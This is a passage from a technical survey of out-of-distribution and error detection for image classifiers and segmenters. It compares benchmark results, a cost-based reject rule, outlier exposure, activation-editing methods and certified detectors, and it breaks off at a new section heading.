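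| Method | How it works | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Highest class probability | 0.901 | 0.849 |
| Outlier exposure | Trains the network on outlier images as well | 0.900 | 0.838 |
| LogitNorm | Normalises the logits during training | 0.888 | 0.796 |
| Maximum logit | Uses the highest logit | 0.850 | 0.777 |
| Energy | Combines all the logits into one score | 0.847 | 0.768 |
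| ReAct | Clips unusually high internal values | 0.799 | 0.749 |
| ODIN | Alters the input slightly and rescales the logits | 0.795 | 0.690 |

All six methods also fell below the baseline on the other two networks, and the team saw the same pattern on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. Outlier exposure did only slight damage on CIFAR-10, where it beat the baseline on one other measure, the area under the precision-recall curve for errors. The methods that only change the score did more harm, especially ODIN.

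Zhu and colleagues attribute the conflict to where errors and OOD inputs lie. Errors on familiar inputs cluster where classes overlap. OOD inputs can lie there too, but also far beyond a class on the side away from the overlap, where the classifier is very confident.

Suppose each input is a single number from one of two equally common classes, which follow normal distributions centred on −2 and 2 with a standard deviation of 1. At 0 both classes are equally likely, so the classifier is wrong half the time. At 4 it is almost never wrong. But inputs near 4 are only half as common as inputs near 0, so a detector that rejects the rarest inputs first will reject an input at 4 before one at 0. A detector that relies on class probability will accept an input at 8, even though it is six standard deviations from the centre of the nearest class, because the classifier assigns nearly all the probability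 to that class.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared methods from several research fields on six image datasets. They measured the error rate on accepted images, averaged over all thresholds. They preferred this measure to AUROC because some methods change the classifier itself. Such a method could get a better AUROC by adding errors that are easy to spot, even though this would make the system worse.

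None of the methods beat simple scores based on class probability across the full range of tests. The next table shows average error rates, multiplied by 1,000, for a vision transformer (a type of image network) on CIFAR-100, so lower is better. The new-class tests leave out errors on familiar images. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes.

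| Test images | Highest class probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| New varieties of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

The Mahalanobis distance helps with two of the three new-class sets and does worse everywhere else. On new varieties of known classes, the average error rate more than doubles.

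Rounding can also make the simple score look worse than it is. With 32-bit numbers, a very confident network often gives many images a probability of exactly 1, so the score can't rank them. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for finding errors from 0.859 to 0.949. Comparisons that used 32-bit numbers may therefore have overstated the advantage of new methods over the simple score.

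### Shifted inputs that the model gets right

Changed appearance is where the definitions conflict most. A blurred photograph of a dog differs from the training images, but "dog" is still the right answer. Papers have scored such images in three ways:

| Test | Blurred dog, model right | Blurred dog, model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Any shift counts as OOD | Should reject | Should reject |
| Full-spectrum detection | Should accept | Should accept |
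| Failure detection | Should accept | Should reject |

In full-spectrum detection, only a new class counts as OOD, and the test includes images of known classes with a changed appearance. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that leading methods performed much worse under this test. They relied heavily on appearance, so they tended to reject these images. Earlier benchmarks missed this weakness because they left such images out or counted them as OOD. A simple model of low-level image statistics detected the change in appearance almost perfectly, which suggests that a high score on the older tests required little ability to recognise new content.

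A detector that passes the full-spectrum test may still be unsafe, because it gets credit for accepting a blurred image even when the model gets that image wrong. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) separates detecting unfamiliar inputs from detecting wrong answers. Under its definition of failure detection, a detector is not penalized for rejecting a shifted image that would have caused an error. This test is more relevant for a wrapper that has to stop wrong answers. Full-spectrum detection suits a system whose primary model handles the expected shifts well.

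### Do the methods detect unfamiliarity?

Most of these experiments used small images and networks that are now several years old. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) also tested larger models and raised a more basic objection, arguing that common methods do not measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Feature-based methods measure whether the model represents the input in an unusual way, while logit-based methods measure whether the model is unsure which known class to choose.

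A classifier learns only the features that help it tell its own classes apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and their features overlapped so much that the Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Researchers estimated how well any method using a network's features could do by training a linear classifier on features from both familiar and OOD images. A real detector would not have those OOD images for training. Even with features from a very large network, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on a difficult set of new classes. The researchers also found that the most useful features for detecting one OOD dataset worked poorly for others, so a developer cannot select the right features without knowing which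 OOD inputs the system will encounter.

Detectors that use logits can mistake familiar images for OOD ones and also accept images that are OOD. Many familiar ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the model is justifiably uncertain which one to name. Logits separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks also gave confident answers to many OOD images. Methods using logits accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average across 14 models, at thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images.

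Some of these failures may matter less in a wrapper that has to stop wrong answers. Flagging a photograph of several objects is a mistake in OOD detection but may be useful in error detection, because the model is more likely to be wrong about such a photograph. Accepting a dog as a cat with high confidence is a mistake in both. The 2025 evidence therefore strengthens the case against these methods as OOD detectors, but it does not show that error detection is solved.

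Modelling the training data directly does not remove the problem either. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An input at −3 is much rarer among familiar inputs than one at 2. But an input at −3 is almost certainly familiar, because OOD inputs hardly ever fall there, while an input at 2 is about seven times as likely among OOD inputs as among familiar ones. A detector therefore has to compare the two distributions, which requires some knowledge of the OOD inputs.

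### A rule with two costs

A system may need to reject both likely errors and OOD inputs. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derived the rule that does this at the lowest expected cost. If a wrong answer on a familiar input costs 1, the other terms are:

- $r(x)$ is the probability that the model's answer is wrong, assuming the input is familiar.
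- $p_I(x)$ and $p_O(x)$ measure how common the input is among familiar inputs and among OOD inputs, and $g(x) = p_O(x)/p_I(x)$ is their ratio.
- $\pi$ is the OOD share of all inputs.
- $\varepsilon_1$ is the cost of rejecting a familiar input.
- $\varepsilon_2$ is the cost of answering an OOD input, and $\varepsilon_3$ is the smaller cost of rejecting one.

The system should answer when that costs less than rejecting:

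$$(1-\pi)\,p_I(x)\,r(x) + \pi\,p_O(x)\,\varepsilon_2 \;<\; (1-\pi)\,p_I(x)\,\varepsilon_1 + \pi\,p_O(x)\,\varepsilon_3$$

Dividing by $(1-\pi)\,p_I(x)$ and collecting the OOD terms gives the rule:

$$r(x) + (\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_3)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x) \;<\; \varepsilon_1$$

This example uses two of the pedestrian images, with invented values. The penalty for rejecting a familiar input is a tenth of the penalty for an error ($\varepsilon_1 = 0.1$), and we set $\varepsilon_2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon_3 = 0$. The system accepts an image if its score is below 0.1.

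| Image | $r(x)$ | $g(x)$ | Score if 1% of inputs are OOD | Score if 0.1% are OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult half out of the frame | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.301, reject | 0.300, reject |
| Traffic cone | 0.02 | 50 | 0.525, reject | 0.070, accept |

The adult looks familiar, so a pure OOD detector would accept the image, but the risk of error is high enough for the rule to reject it. The cone closely resembles a pedestrian to the model, so a detector that used only $r(x)$ would accept it. The rule rejects the cone when 1% of inputs are OOD but accepts it when 0.1% are. If the penalty for answering an OOD input were 5 instead of 1, the cone's score in the last column would rise to 0.27 and the rule would reject it.

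Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, reached a rule of the same form and showed that it includes the two older approaches as special cases. The rule depends only on the risk of error when accepting OOD inputs carries no penalty, and only on the ratio $g(x)$ when errors on familiar inputs carry no penalty.

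Using the highest class probability alone to detect unfamiliar inputs can provably fail badly. If a classifier assigns equal probability to each of ten classes for every input, its highest probability is always 0.1. No threshold on that probability can then separate inputs that certainly belong to one of the ten classes from inputs that almost certainly belong to an eleventh.

The rule applies a penalty of $\varepsilon_2$ for answering any OOD input, even if the answer is right, so it penalizes answering on the adult at dusk. If developers care only about correctness, the model is wrong on 60% of OOD inputs, and every rejection, needed or not, has a penalty of 0.1, they can instead use $\varepsilon_2 = 0.6$ and $\varepsilon_3 = 0.1$. This still applies the same average penalty to answering every OOD input, whereas an ideal error detector would separate the inputs the model gets right from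 those it gets wrong.

In a simulation with three overlapping classes, Franc and colleagues required the system to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. With the best possible OOD detector, the system got 15.7% of the accepted familiar inputs wrong. Combining the OOD score with the error detector's score reduced this to 13.3%. The best possible error detector alone could not meet the limit on OOD inputs. The OOD detector and the combination both had an AUROC of 0.88, so this common measure did not reflect their different error rates.

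The gains on real images were much smaller. With CIFAR-10 as familiar data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the error rate on accepted familiar images was 0.676% using the highest class probability, 0.665% using distance to the nearest training images and 0.652% using both. The combination was not the best on every measure for every dataset. Its main advantage was nearly matching the better of its two parts at each job.

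The largest obstacle is that nobody knows $p_O(x)$ in advance. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) proved in *SCOD* that no algorithm can reliably learn a near-optimal rule from familiar data alone if it has to work for every possible pair of distributions. More training images do not help, because they contain no information about which unfamiliar inputs will appear. An algorithm can still work if developers make assumptions about the OOD inputs or collect examples of them.

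The 2024 paper proposes collecting them from the system in use. Developers record unlabelled inputs, a mixture of familiar and OOD ones, and train a second classifier to tell this mixture from the original training data. The classifier's output estimates $g(x)$. The method outperformed existing OOD detectors in the paper's tests, but it learns about a new kind of input only after the system has started to receive it.

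### The case for rejecting a right answer

A defender of OOD detection could argue that the wrapper should reject the adult at dusk even though the model found them. If the developers tested the model only by day, they have no measured error rate for dusk, and one correct detection is weak evidence that the model will be right the next time. Narasimhan and colleagues similarly justify OOD detection as a way for a classifier to abstain on inputs to which nobody can reasonably expect it to generalise.

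A short run of successes would not provide much evidence either. A model that fails on 14% of dusk images still has about a 5% chance of getting 20 independent ones right, so 20 successes out of 20 cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 14% at 95% confidence.

The same doubt applies to an error detector. Its developers tested it on errors they could label, and it may miss errors made under new conditions. In the runway study, the monitor tied to the model did better than the OOD monitor on clean images but missed most errors in heavy noise. An ideal error detector would be better than an ideal OOD detector, but a real one may fail in the same conditions as the model it checks.

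This is a good argument for rejecting inputs from untested conditions, but those are not always the inputs that differ from the training data. If the team tests the model on several thousand dusk images and finds an acceptable error rate, it has the missing evidence, and rejecting dusk images as unfamiliar only reduces availability. The argument also does not justify accepting familiar inputs that the model is known to get wrong.

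Guérin and colleagues recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch, using test sets that include OOD inputs. Few earlier papers on error detection had included such inputs. Dario and colleagues adopted the idea of model scope in 2026 with slightly different wording, describing an input as out of scope if the model cannot guarantee adequate performance on it. By this description, an image taken at dusk could count as out of scope even if the model happened to answer correctly. In their runway measurements, however, they still score each image by whether the model's answer was right.

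## Changing a network to make detection easier

Many detectors work better if developers first change the primary model so that familiar and unfamiliar inputs produce more distinct outputs. Developers can retrain the model on examples of unfamiliar inputs, attach an extra module to it, or edit its internal values while it runs. If the changed model also supplies the system's answers, some of those answers may become wrong.

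### Outlier exposure

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) proposes training a classifier on additional images that belong to none of its classes. These outliers need no labels. The network learns to classify familiar images as usual and to spread its probability evenly over the classes for outliers. This makes a low maximum class probability a better sign that an input is unfamiliar.

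For a classifier with $K$ classes that gives class $k$ the probability $f_k(x)$, the combined loss is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\text{familiar}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\,\text{outlier}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log f_k(x')\Big]$$

The task loss, on the left, is small when the correct class gets a high probability. The outlier loss, on the right, is smallest when every class gets the same probability, $1/K$. With ten classes, an outlier that gets 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others has a loss of 4.15, compared with 2.30 for an even spread. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the outlier loss counts, and setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training.

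Hendrycks and colleagues used a weight of 0.5 for images and 1 for text to keep the effect on accuracy negligible. They gave trained image classifiers ten more passes through the data with the combined loss. At a threshold that caught 95% of OOD images, false alarms on familiar images fell from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 66.3% to 14.0% for Tiny ImageNet. The outliers had to be varied, because when the team used images distorted with noise, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else.

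The two losses conflict when a familiar image and an outlier have similar features. Suppose the training set contains cats and the outliers include foxes. Let $h$ be the features the last layer receives for a cat, and $h'$ those for a fox. A training step on the cat changes the weights for "cat" in proportion to $(1 - f_{cat})\,h$, which raises the cat score. A step on the fox changes the same weights in proportion to $-\lambda\,(f_{cat} - 1/K)\,h'$, which lowers it. If $h$ and $h'$ are nearly the same, each step partly undoes the other.

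In the extreme case, the features are identical and cats are as common among the familiar images as foxes are among the outliers. The combined loss is then lowest when

$$f_{cat} = \frac{1 + \lambda/K}{1 + \lambda}$$

With ten classes and a weight of 0.5, the network assigns 70% to "cat" and 3.3% to every other class. "Cat" is still the answer, so accuracy has not changed, but the network is less confident. In a real network, the two losses also share all the earlier layers, so training on outliers can improve or worsen the features.

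### Accuracy before and after

Besides *OpenOOD v1.5*, two papers report accuracy and detection results for the same network design with and without outlier exposure: *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) and *The Best of Both Worlds* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024). The AUROC below uses the highest class probability as the detection score. The papers use different sets of OOD images, so results are comparable only within a row.

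| Source | Familiar images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenOOD v1.5* | CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 94.6% | 0.880 | 0.948 |
| *OpenOOD v1.5* | CIFAR-100 | 77.3% | 76.8% | 0.803 | 0.883 |
| *OpenOOD v1.5* | ImageNet-200 | 86.4% | 85.8% | 0.833 | 0.848 |
| Meinke and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 94.9% | 0.938 | 0.973 |
| Meinke and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 77.4% | 77.3% | 0.819 | 0.923 |
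| Meinke and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet | 96.3% | 97.1% | 0.923 | 0.969 |
| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 96.0% | 0.893 | 0.987 |
| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 81.0% | 80.2% | 0.802 | 0.953 |
| Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet-200 | 85.2% | 84.9% | 0.870 | 0.891 |

Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in eight of the nine comparisons, and some of those falls are hardly larger than the variation between training runs. In the ninth, on Restricted ImageNet, accuracy rose, cutting the error rate by about a fifth. The classifier there distinguishes nine groups of animals, and the outliers were ImageNet photographs of everything else. Perhaps the additional photographs helped the network learn better features.

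The gains in detection are large on CIFAR and small on ImageNet-200. Part of the CIFAR gain in *OpenOOD v1.5* may come from the choice of training outliers. The benchmark took them from ImageNet, and one of the two OOD test sets in those rows also contains ImageNet photographs, though from different classes. On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure made detection slightly worse for OOD images that differ more from the familiar ones, lowering the AUROC from 0.901 to 0.890.

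Other training methods in the benchmark did more damage. UDG, which also uses outliers, cut accuracy on ImageNet-200 from 86.4% to 68.1% and made detection worse. CSI, which uses none, cut accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.3% to 61.6%. RotPred, which also trains the network to recognise how far an image has been rotated, left accuracy on CIFAR-10 about the same and raised the AUROC from 0.880 to 0.927, but on CIFAR-100 both fell. A loss of accuracy therefore does not reliably come with better detection, and a developer has to measure both on the network in question.

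### Segmentation and the frozen network

A semantic segmentation network assigns a class, such as road, fence or person, to each pixel, so a detector can mark the unfamiliar part of a scene instead of rejecting the whole image. To retrain a segmenter for this purpose, researchers add outlier photographs to the training set or paste objects from those photographs into street scenes. They train the network to be uncertain about the outlier pixels.

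Liu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, measured how retraining a network for detection affects its accuracy on the ordinary segmentation task. They used Cityscapes, a set of urban driving images with 19 classes. Accuracy is usually measured by the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which for each class divides the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true region by the number in either, and then averages over the classes. Retraining with a method called PEBAL lowered the mIoU by 1.27 percentage points, and another method, Meta-OoD, lowered it by 0.95.

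One class can lose more than the average does. If the whole 1.27-point fall came from a single class, that class would have lost 24 points. Liu and colleagues warn that a retrained network may label pixels of rarer classes, such as fences and pavements, as road. For a car, that mistake would matter more than confusing two kinds of building.

Their alternative, residual pattern learning, freezes the segmenter and trains only an added module. Let $z$ be the features from the segmenter's early layers, $F$ its next block of layers, $S$ its final layers and $R$ the new module. The system computes two segmentations:

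$$\tilde{y} = S\big(F(z)\big) \qquad\qquad \hat{y} = S\big(F(z) + R(z)\big)$$

The segmenter uses $\tilde{y}$ as its answer and $\hat{y}$ only to detect anomalies. The module was trained to make $\hat{y}$ agree with $\tilde{y}$ on familiar pixels and to raise the energy to at least zero on pasted ones. The energy is $E = -\log\sum_k e^{\hat{y}_k}$, where $\hat{y}_k$ is the score for class $k$. A confident network produces large class scores and therefore low energy, so high energy marks a pixel as anomalous. The segmenter's accuracy stays the same because its weights and the path to its answer are unchanged.

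Freezing the segmenter did not make detection worse. On RoadAnomaly, 60 photographs containing unusual objects, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate was 44.6% for PEBAL and 17.7% for the new method. Much of the improvement came from an additional training step that teaches the module to separate familiar from outlier pixels in different surroundings, without which the rate was 30.7%.

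The method still adds computation, because the system has to run a module with 30.9 million parameters and rerun the segmenter's final layers for every image. The module also depends on the segmenter it was built for. When the team trained it as a separate classifier, without adding its output to the segmenter's features, the false positive rate on a set of small road obstacles rose from 4.5% to 17.2%.

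Freezing also does not prevent false alarms on familiar pixels. At a fixed threshold, the full method wrongly flagged about 1,950 of the 1.8 million pixels in an average Cityscapes image. Without the additional training step it flagged about 4,360, and tripling the weight of the outlier loss raised this to about 19,800. The segmentation was equally good in all three cases, but a wrapper that discarded the flagged pixels would have lost about ten times as much of it in the third case as in the first.

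### Editing activations

Developers can also leave the weights alone and change the activations, the values that one layer passes to the next. They usually do this just before the last layer, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of the activations. The detector then calculates its own score, usually the energy, from the resulting class scores.

ReAct clips any activation above a limit, because OOD images tend to produce a few very high ones. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) introduces ASH, which instead sets the lowest activations, often 90% of them, to zero. One version, ASH-S, then multiplies the rest by $e^r$, where $r$ is the sum of all the activations divided by the sum of those it kept. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues,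 2023) introduces SCALE, which calculates the same factor but multiplies every activation by it, without removing any.

An invented network with four activations and two classes shows how the edits can affect the answer. The cat score is the sum of the first, third and fourth activations. The dog score is 0.5 times the first activation plus 1.5 times the second.

| Edit | Activations | Cat score | Dog score | Answer |
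|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 3, 1, 1 | 8 | 7.5 | Cat |
| ReAct, limit of 4 | 4, 3, 1, 1 | 6 | 6.5 | Dog |
| ASH-S, removing half | 20.4, 10.2, 0, 0 | 20.4 | 25.5 | Dog |
| SCALE, same factor | 20.4, 10.2, 3.4, 3.4 | 27.2 | 25.5 | Cat |

Clipping lowers the first activation, which counts twice as much towards the cat score as towards the dog score. Removing the low values takes away two activations that count only towards the cat score. Multiplying every activation by the same factor leaves the cat score higher. Xu and colleagues conclude that SCALE does not reduce accuracy. This holds only if the last layer adds no constant to the class scores, or adds the same one to each. Otherwise a very close decision could change, since the factor does not apply to the constants.

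Djurisic and colleagues measured how much accuracy a ResNet-50 loses on ImageNet when the edited activations also produce the answer. The last column gives the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images.

| Edit | Accuracy | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None, energy score | 76.1% | 58.4% |
| ReAct | 73.8% | 31.4% |
| ASH-B, removing 65% | 74.1% | 22.7% |
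| ASH-S, removing 90% | 75.0% | 22.8% |

ASH-B gives all the remaining activations the same value. ASH-S lowers accuracy slowly at first, to 76.0% when it removes 65% of the activations, but accuracy drops to 65.0% when it removes 99%.

A system can avoid the loss of accuracy by taking its answer from the unedited activations. *OpenOOD v1.5* reports the same accuracy, 76.2%, for the plain network, ReAct and ASH, as this arrangement would produce. It adds little computation if the edit comes just before the last layer, because the edited and unedited passes share everything up to that point. In a ResNet-50, the last layer multiplies 2,048 activations by weights for 1,000 classes, which takes about two million of the network's roughly four billion multiplications. An edit in an earlier layer would require repeating everything after it, and would also work less well, since Djurisic and colleagues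 found that both accuracy and detection got worse as they moved ASH towards the input.

"Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection" presents ASH as a single pipeline for classification and out-of-distribution detection, with no second pass. Used this way, ASH reduces accuracy because the classification comes from the modified activations. A developer with enough compute to run the last layer again on the unmodified activations can avoid this loss.

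It is less certain that the edits improve detection on a given network. According to Xu and colleagues, scaling helps because high activations make up a smaller share of the total for familiar images than for OOD ones. The factor $e^r$ is therefore larger for familiar images and raises their scores more. By the same reasoning, removing low activations takes more away from familiar images and should make detection worse, and they found that it did. Djurisic and colleagues, however, found that removing 60% of the activations without scaling reduced the share of accepted OOD images from 58.4% to 50.3%. The two teams used different OOD images, which may explain the disagreement.

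*Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) found that ASH worked well on convolutional networks but failed on vision transformers. Xu and colleagues' explanation assumes that negative activations have been set to zero, which is usual in convolutional networks but not at the end of a transformer.

The benefit can disappear even on convolutional networks. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) added ReAct and ASH-S to nine detector scores on two such networks. ASH-S made almost no difference on average, and ReAct made the average result worse for every score, although it helped some scores on CIFAR-100. Work on the idea continues in *Catalyst* (2026), which includes versions that combine scaling with ReAct. Those versions clip activations, so a system that uses them would again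 need to take its answer from the unedited activations.

### Detection and noisy images

The accuracy figures so far for outlier exposure are for ordinary test images, which resemble the training images. Zhang and colleagues also added random noise to the test images, which changes their appearance but not the right answer. The table below shows some of their results. The last column is the share of images from new classes that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of images from familiar classes.

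| Familiar images | Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | New-class images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 96.0% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy training | 96.1% | 79.0% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 81.0% | 56.0% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 80.2% | 45.5% | 22.3% |
| ImageNet-200 | Ordinary | 85.2% | 74.8% | 58.2% |
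| ImageNet-200 | Outlier exposure | 84.9% | 74.8% | 53.6% |

Energy training also uses outliers, but it raises their energy instead of evening out the class probabilities the network assigns them. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure reduced accuracy by less than 0.1 points on clean images and by almost 15 points on noisy ones. A team that tested only on clean images would have concluded that improving detection barely reduced accuracy. If such noise can occur within the system's ODD, the team has to include it in the accuracy test.

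The size of the loss depends on which outliers are used. With a different outlier set, the same method scored 80.5% on noisy CIFAR-10 images instead of 72.6%. On ImageNet-200 the method lost almost nothing, but detection did not improve much either.

The weight $\lambda$ also matters. Zhang and colleagues varied it for outlier exposure on CIFAR-10:

| Weight | Errors on noisy images | New-class images accepted |
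|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 35.2% |
| 0.0005 | 13.6% | 8.4% |
| 0.005 | 15.5% | 6.4% |
| 0.05 | 18.0% | 5.7% |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 5.6% |

Most of the improvement in detection came with the smallest weight. Raising it a thousandfold reduced the share of accepted new-class images by less than three more points but added five points of errors on noisy images. For energy training, the smallest weight they tried cut that share from 20.6% to 14.7% with no increase in errors. (The ordinary network makes fewer errors here than in the previous table, although the paper describes the settings as the same, so it is safer to compare figures only within each table.)

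### Is the conflict unavoidable?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the loss follows from the training objective. Their theorem puts a lower limit on the average task loss on shifted images, those that have changed in appearance only:

$$\text{loss on shifted images} \;\geq\; C - \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{new-class}}\big[L_{out} - \log K\big]^{1/2} - 2d$$

Here $L_{out}$ is the outlier loss, which is at least $\log K$, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the type of model and on the two kinds of images. The term $d$ is the largest amount by which two models of that type can disagree more on shifted images than on new-class images. As training on outliers lowers $L_{out}$ towards $\log K$, the middle term shrinks towards zero and the lower limit rises. If the two kinds of images are similar enough for $d$ to be small, a network that is very uncertain about new classes must also be uncertain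 about shifted images.

The argument depends on $d$ being small. Zhang and colleagues reason that new-class images are so varied that some will resemble familiar or shifted ones, but resemblance in some images is not enough to make $d$ small. If only 5% of new-class images resemble the shifted ones, two sufficiently flexible models could disagree completely about the shifted images and still agree on 95% of the new-class images. That would make $d$ at least 0.95 and lower the limit by 1.9. For comparison, a ten-class model that gives every class the same probability has a loss of only 2.3.

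The theorem is also about loss, which depends on confidence as well as accuracy. A ten-class model that always assigns 19% probability to the right class and 9% to each of the others gets every answer right but has a high loss of 1.66. The theorem helps explain why a network becomes less confident on noisy images, but the evidence that the network gives more wrong answers comes from the experiments.

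The same paper proposes a solution called decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL). The network produces a Dirichlet distribution over possible sets of class probabilities instead of a single set. For three classes, the parameters (80, 10, 10) and (8, 1, 1) both give average probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, but the second distribution is much more spread out. The predicted class depends on the average, so a detector can use the spread without affecting the prediction.

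DUL starts from a trained classifier and continues training it with this loss, slightly simplified here, in which the last two terms are averages over the outliers:

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda\,\max(0,\; h_0 + m - h) + \gamma\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

The $\lambda$ term raises the spread by a margin $m$, where $h_0$ is the spread before the additional training and $h$ is the spread during it. The $\gamma$ term penalises any difference between the new average probabilities, $p$, and the old ones, $p_0$. On CIFAR-10, DUL accepted 5.9% of new-class images and classified 88.0% of noisy images correctly, compared with 87.4% for ordinary training. It also kept its accuracy under noise on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. Energy training detected new classes slightly better on CIFAR-10. Like the other retraining methods, DUL needs a suitable set of outliers.

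Meinke and colleagues had already separated the two jobs in another way, by using two networks. Their system, ProoD, has a classifier and a small discriminator that estimates the probability $p(i|x)$ that an input is familiar. It combines them as follows:

$$p(y|x) = p(i|x)\,p(y|x,i) + \big(1 - p(i|x)\big)\,\frac{1}{K}$$

where $p(y|x,i)$ is the classifier's own output. If the discriminator considers an image unfamiliar, the combined probabilities become almost even. Suppose that there are ten classes, the classifier is 90% sure of "dog" and $p(i|x)$ is 0.1. "Dog" then gets 18% and each of the others about 9%. The system's confidence has collapsed, but its answer is the same, because mixing in an equal amount for every class cannot change their order. A low outlier loss therefore does not have to cost accuracy.

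ProoD was designed to handle attackers who slightly alter an OOD image to make the system confident, which is harder than ordinary detection. It computes an upper limit on $p(i|x)$ that provably holds for any change of up to 0.01 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. To do this, it passes the lowest and highest possible values through the discriminator layer by layer. If the limit is 0.2 and there are ten classes, no such change can raise the system's confidence above $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 = 28\%$.

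ProoD's accuracy on clean images supports the "almost for free" in the paper's title. It matched an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 at 95.0%, scored slightly lower on CIFAR-100 (77.2% against 77.4%), and scored higher on Restricted ImageNet (97.3% against 96.3%). GOOD, an earlier method with similar guarantees, had to build them into the classifier itself and reached only about 87% on CIFAR-10.

These results are for ordinary test images, so they do not settle the question about noise. ProoD trains its classifier with outlier exposure, which lost 15 points on noisy images in the later experiments. A developer could avoid that risk by leaving an ordinary classifier unchanged and adding the discriminator, but detection would then depend more on the discriminator, which is weak by itself. With CIFAR-10 as familiar data and house numbers as OOD data, the discriminator alone had an AUROC of 0.726,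 compared with 0.983 for the full system.

Separating the networks also does not guarantee that the system will use a correct answer. If the discriminator gives noisy images a low $p(i|x)$, the wrapper will reject them even when the classifier is right. The accuracy figures for DUL do not account for such rejections either, since they count every noisy image, whether or not the detector would accept it. Full-spectrum tests, which penalise alarms on such images, would show how much of the conflict remains as reduced availability.

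ProoD's guarantee is limited too. The guaranteed AUROC under attack was between 0.09 and 0.23 on CIFAR-100, depending on the OOD images, and between 0.53 and 0.67 on Restricted ImageNet. Meinke and colleagues add that neither ProoD nor any other method at the time could guarantee a useful false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate.

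## How improving the primary model affects the detector

Developers usually retrain a primary model to improve its task performance, not to help the detector. The system can end up worse protected even if the model gets better at its task. Retraining changes the outputs or internal values that a built-in detector uses. A separate monitor with its own sensor does not use those values, but retraining also changes which mistakes the model makes, and the monitor may be bad at catching the ones that remain.

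### Reasons to expect a benefit

Many developers have assumed that a more accurate classifier is also better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Vaze and colleagues (2022), cited in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), found that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes were also better at recognising images of unknown ones. Galil and colleagues later found the same correlation across many ready-made networks when they used the highest class probability as the detection score. If this held in general, a developer could improve the detector by improving the classifier.

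Some benefit follows from arithmetic. Detectors tend to confuse OOD images with familiar images that the model gets wrong, so a model that makes fewer errors gives the detector fewer difficult cases. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $A_{right}$ the AUROC for separating OOD images from familiar images that the model gets right, and $A_{wrong}$ the AUROC for separating them from familiar images that it gets wrong. Then:

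$$\text{AUROC} = a\,A_{right} + (1-a)\,A_{wrong}$$

Using the highest class probability as the detection score, Krumpl and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.907 for correctly classified inputs and 0.677 for misclassified ones. If accuracy rose from 76% to 81% and neither value changed, the overall AUROC would rise from 0.852 to 0.863. The system could easily lose this small gain if the new training also changed the scores.

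The earlier studies could not separate these effects because they compared networks of different designs and sizes. A larger network may be more accurate and also have features that suit the detector, without one causing the other. Krumpl and colleagues also cite work that found a negative correlation in large-scale tests.

### Fifty-six versions of one network

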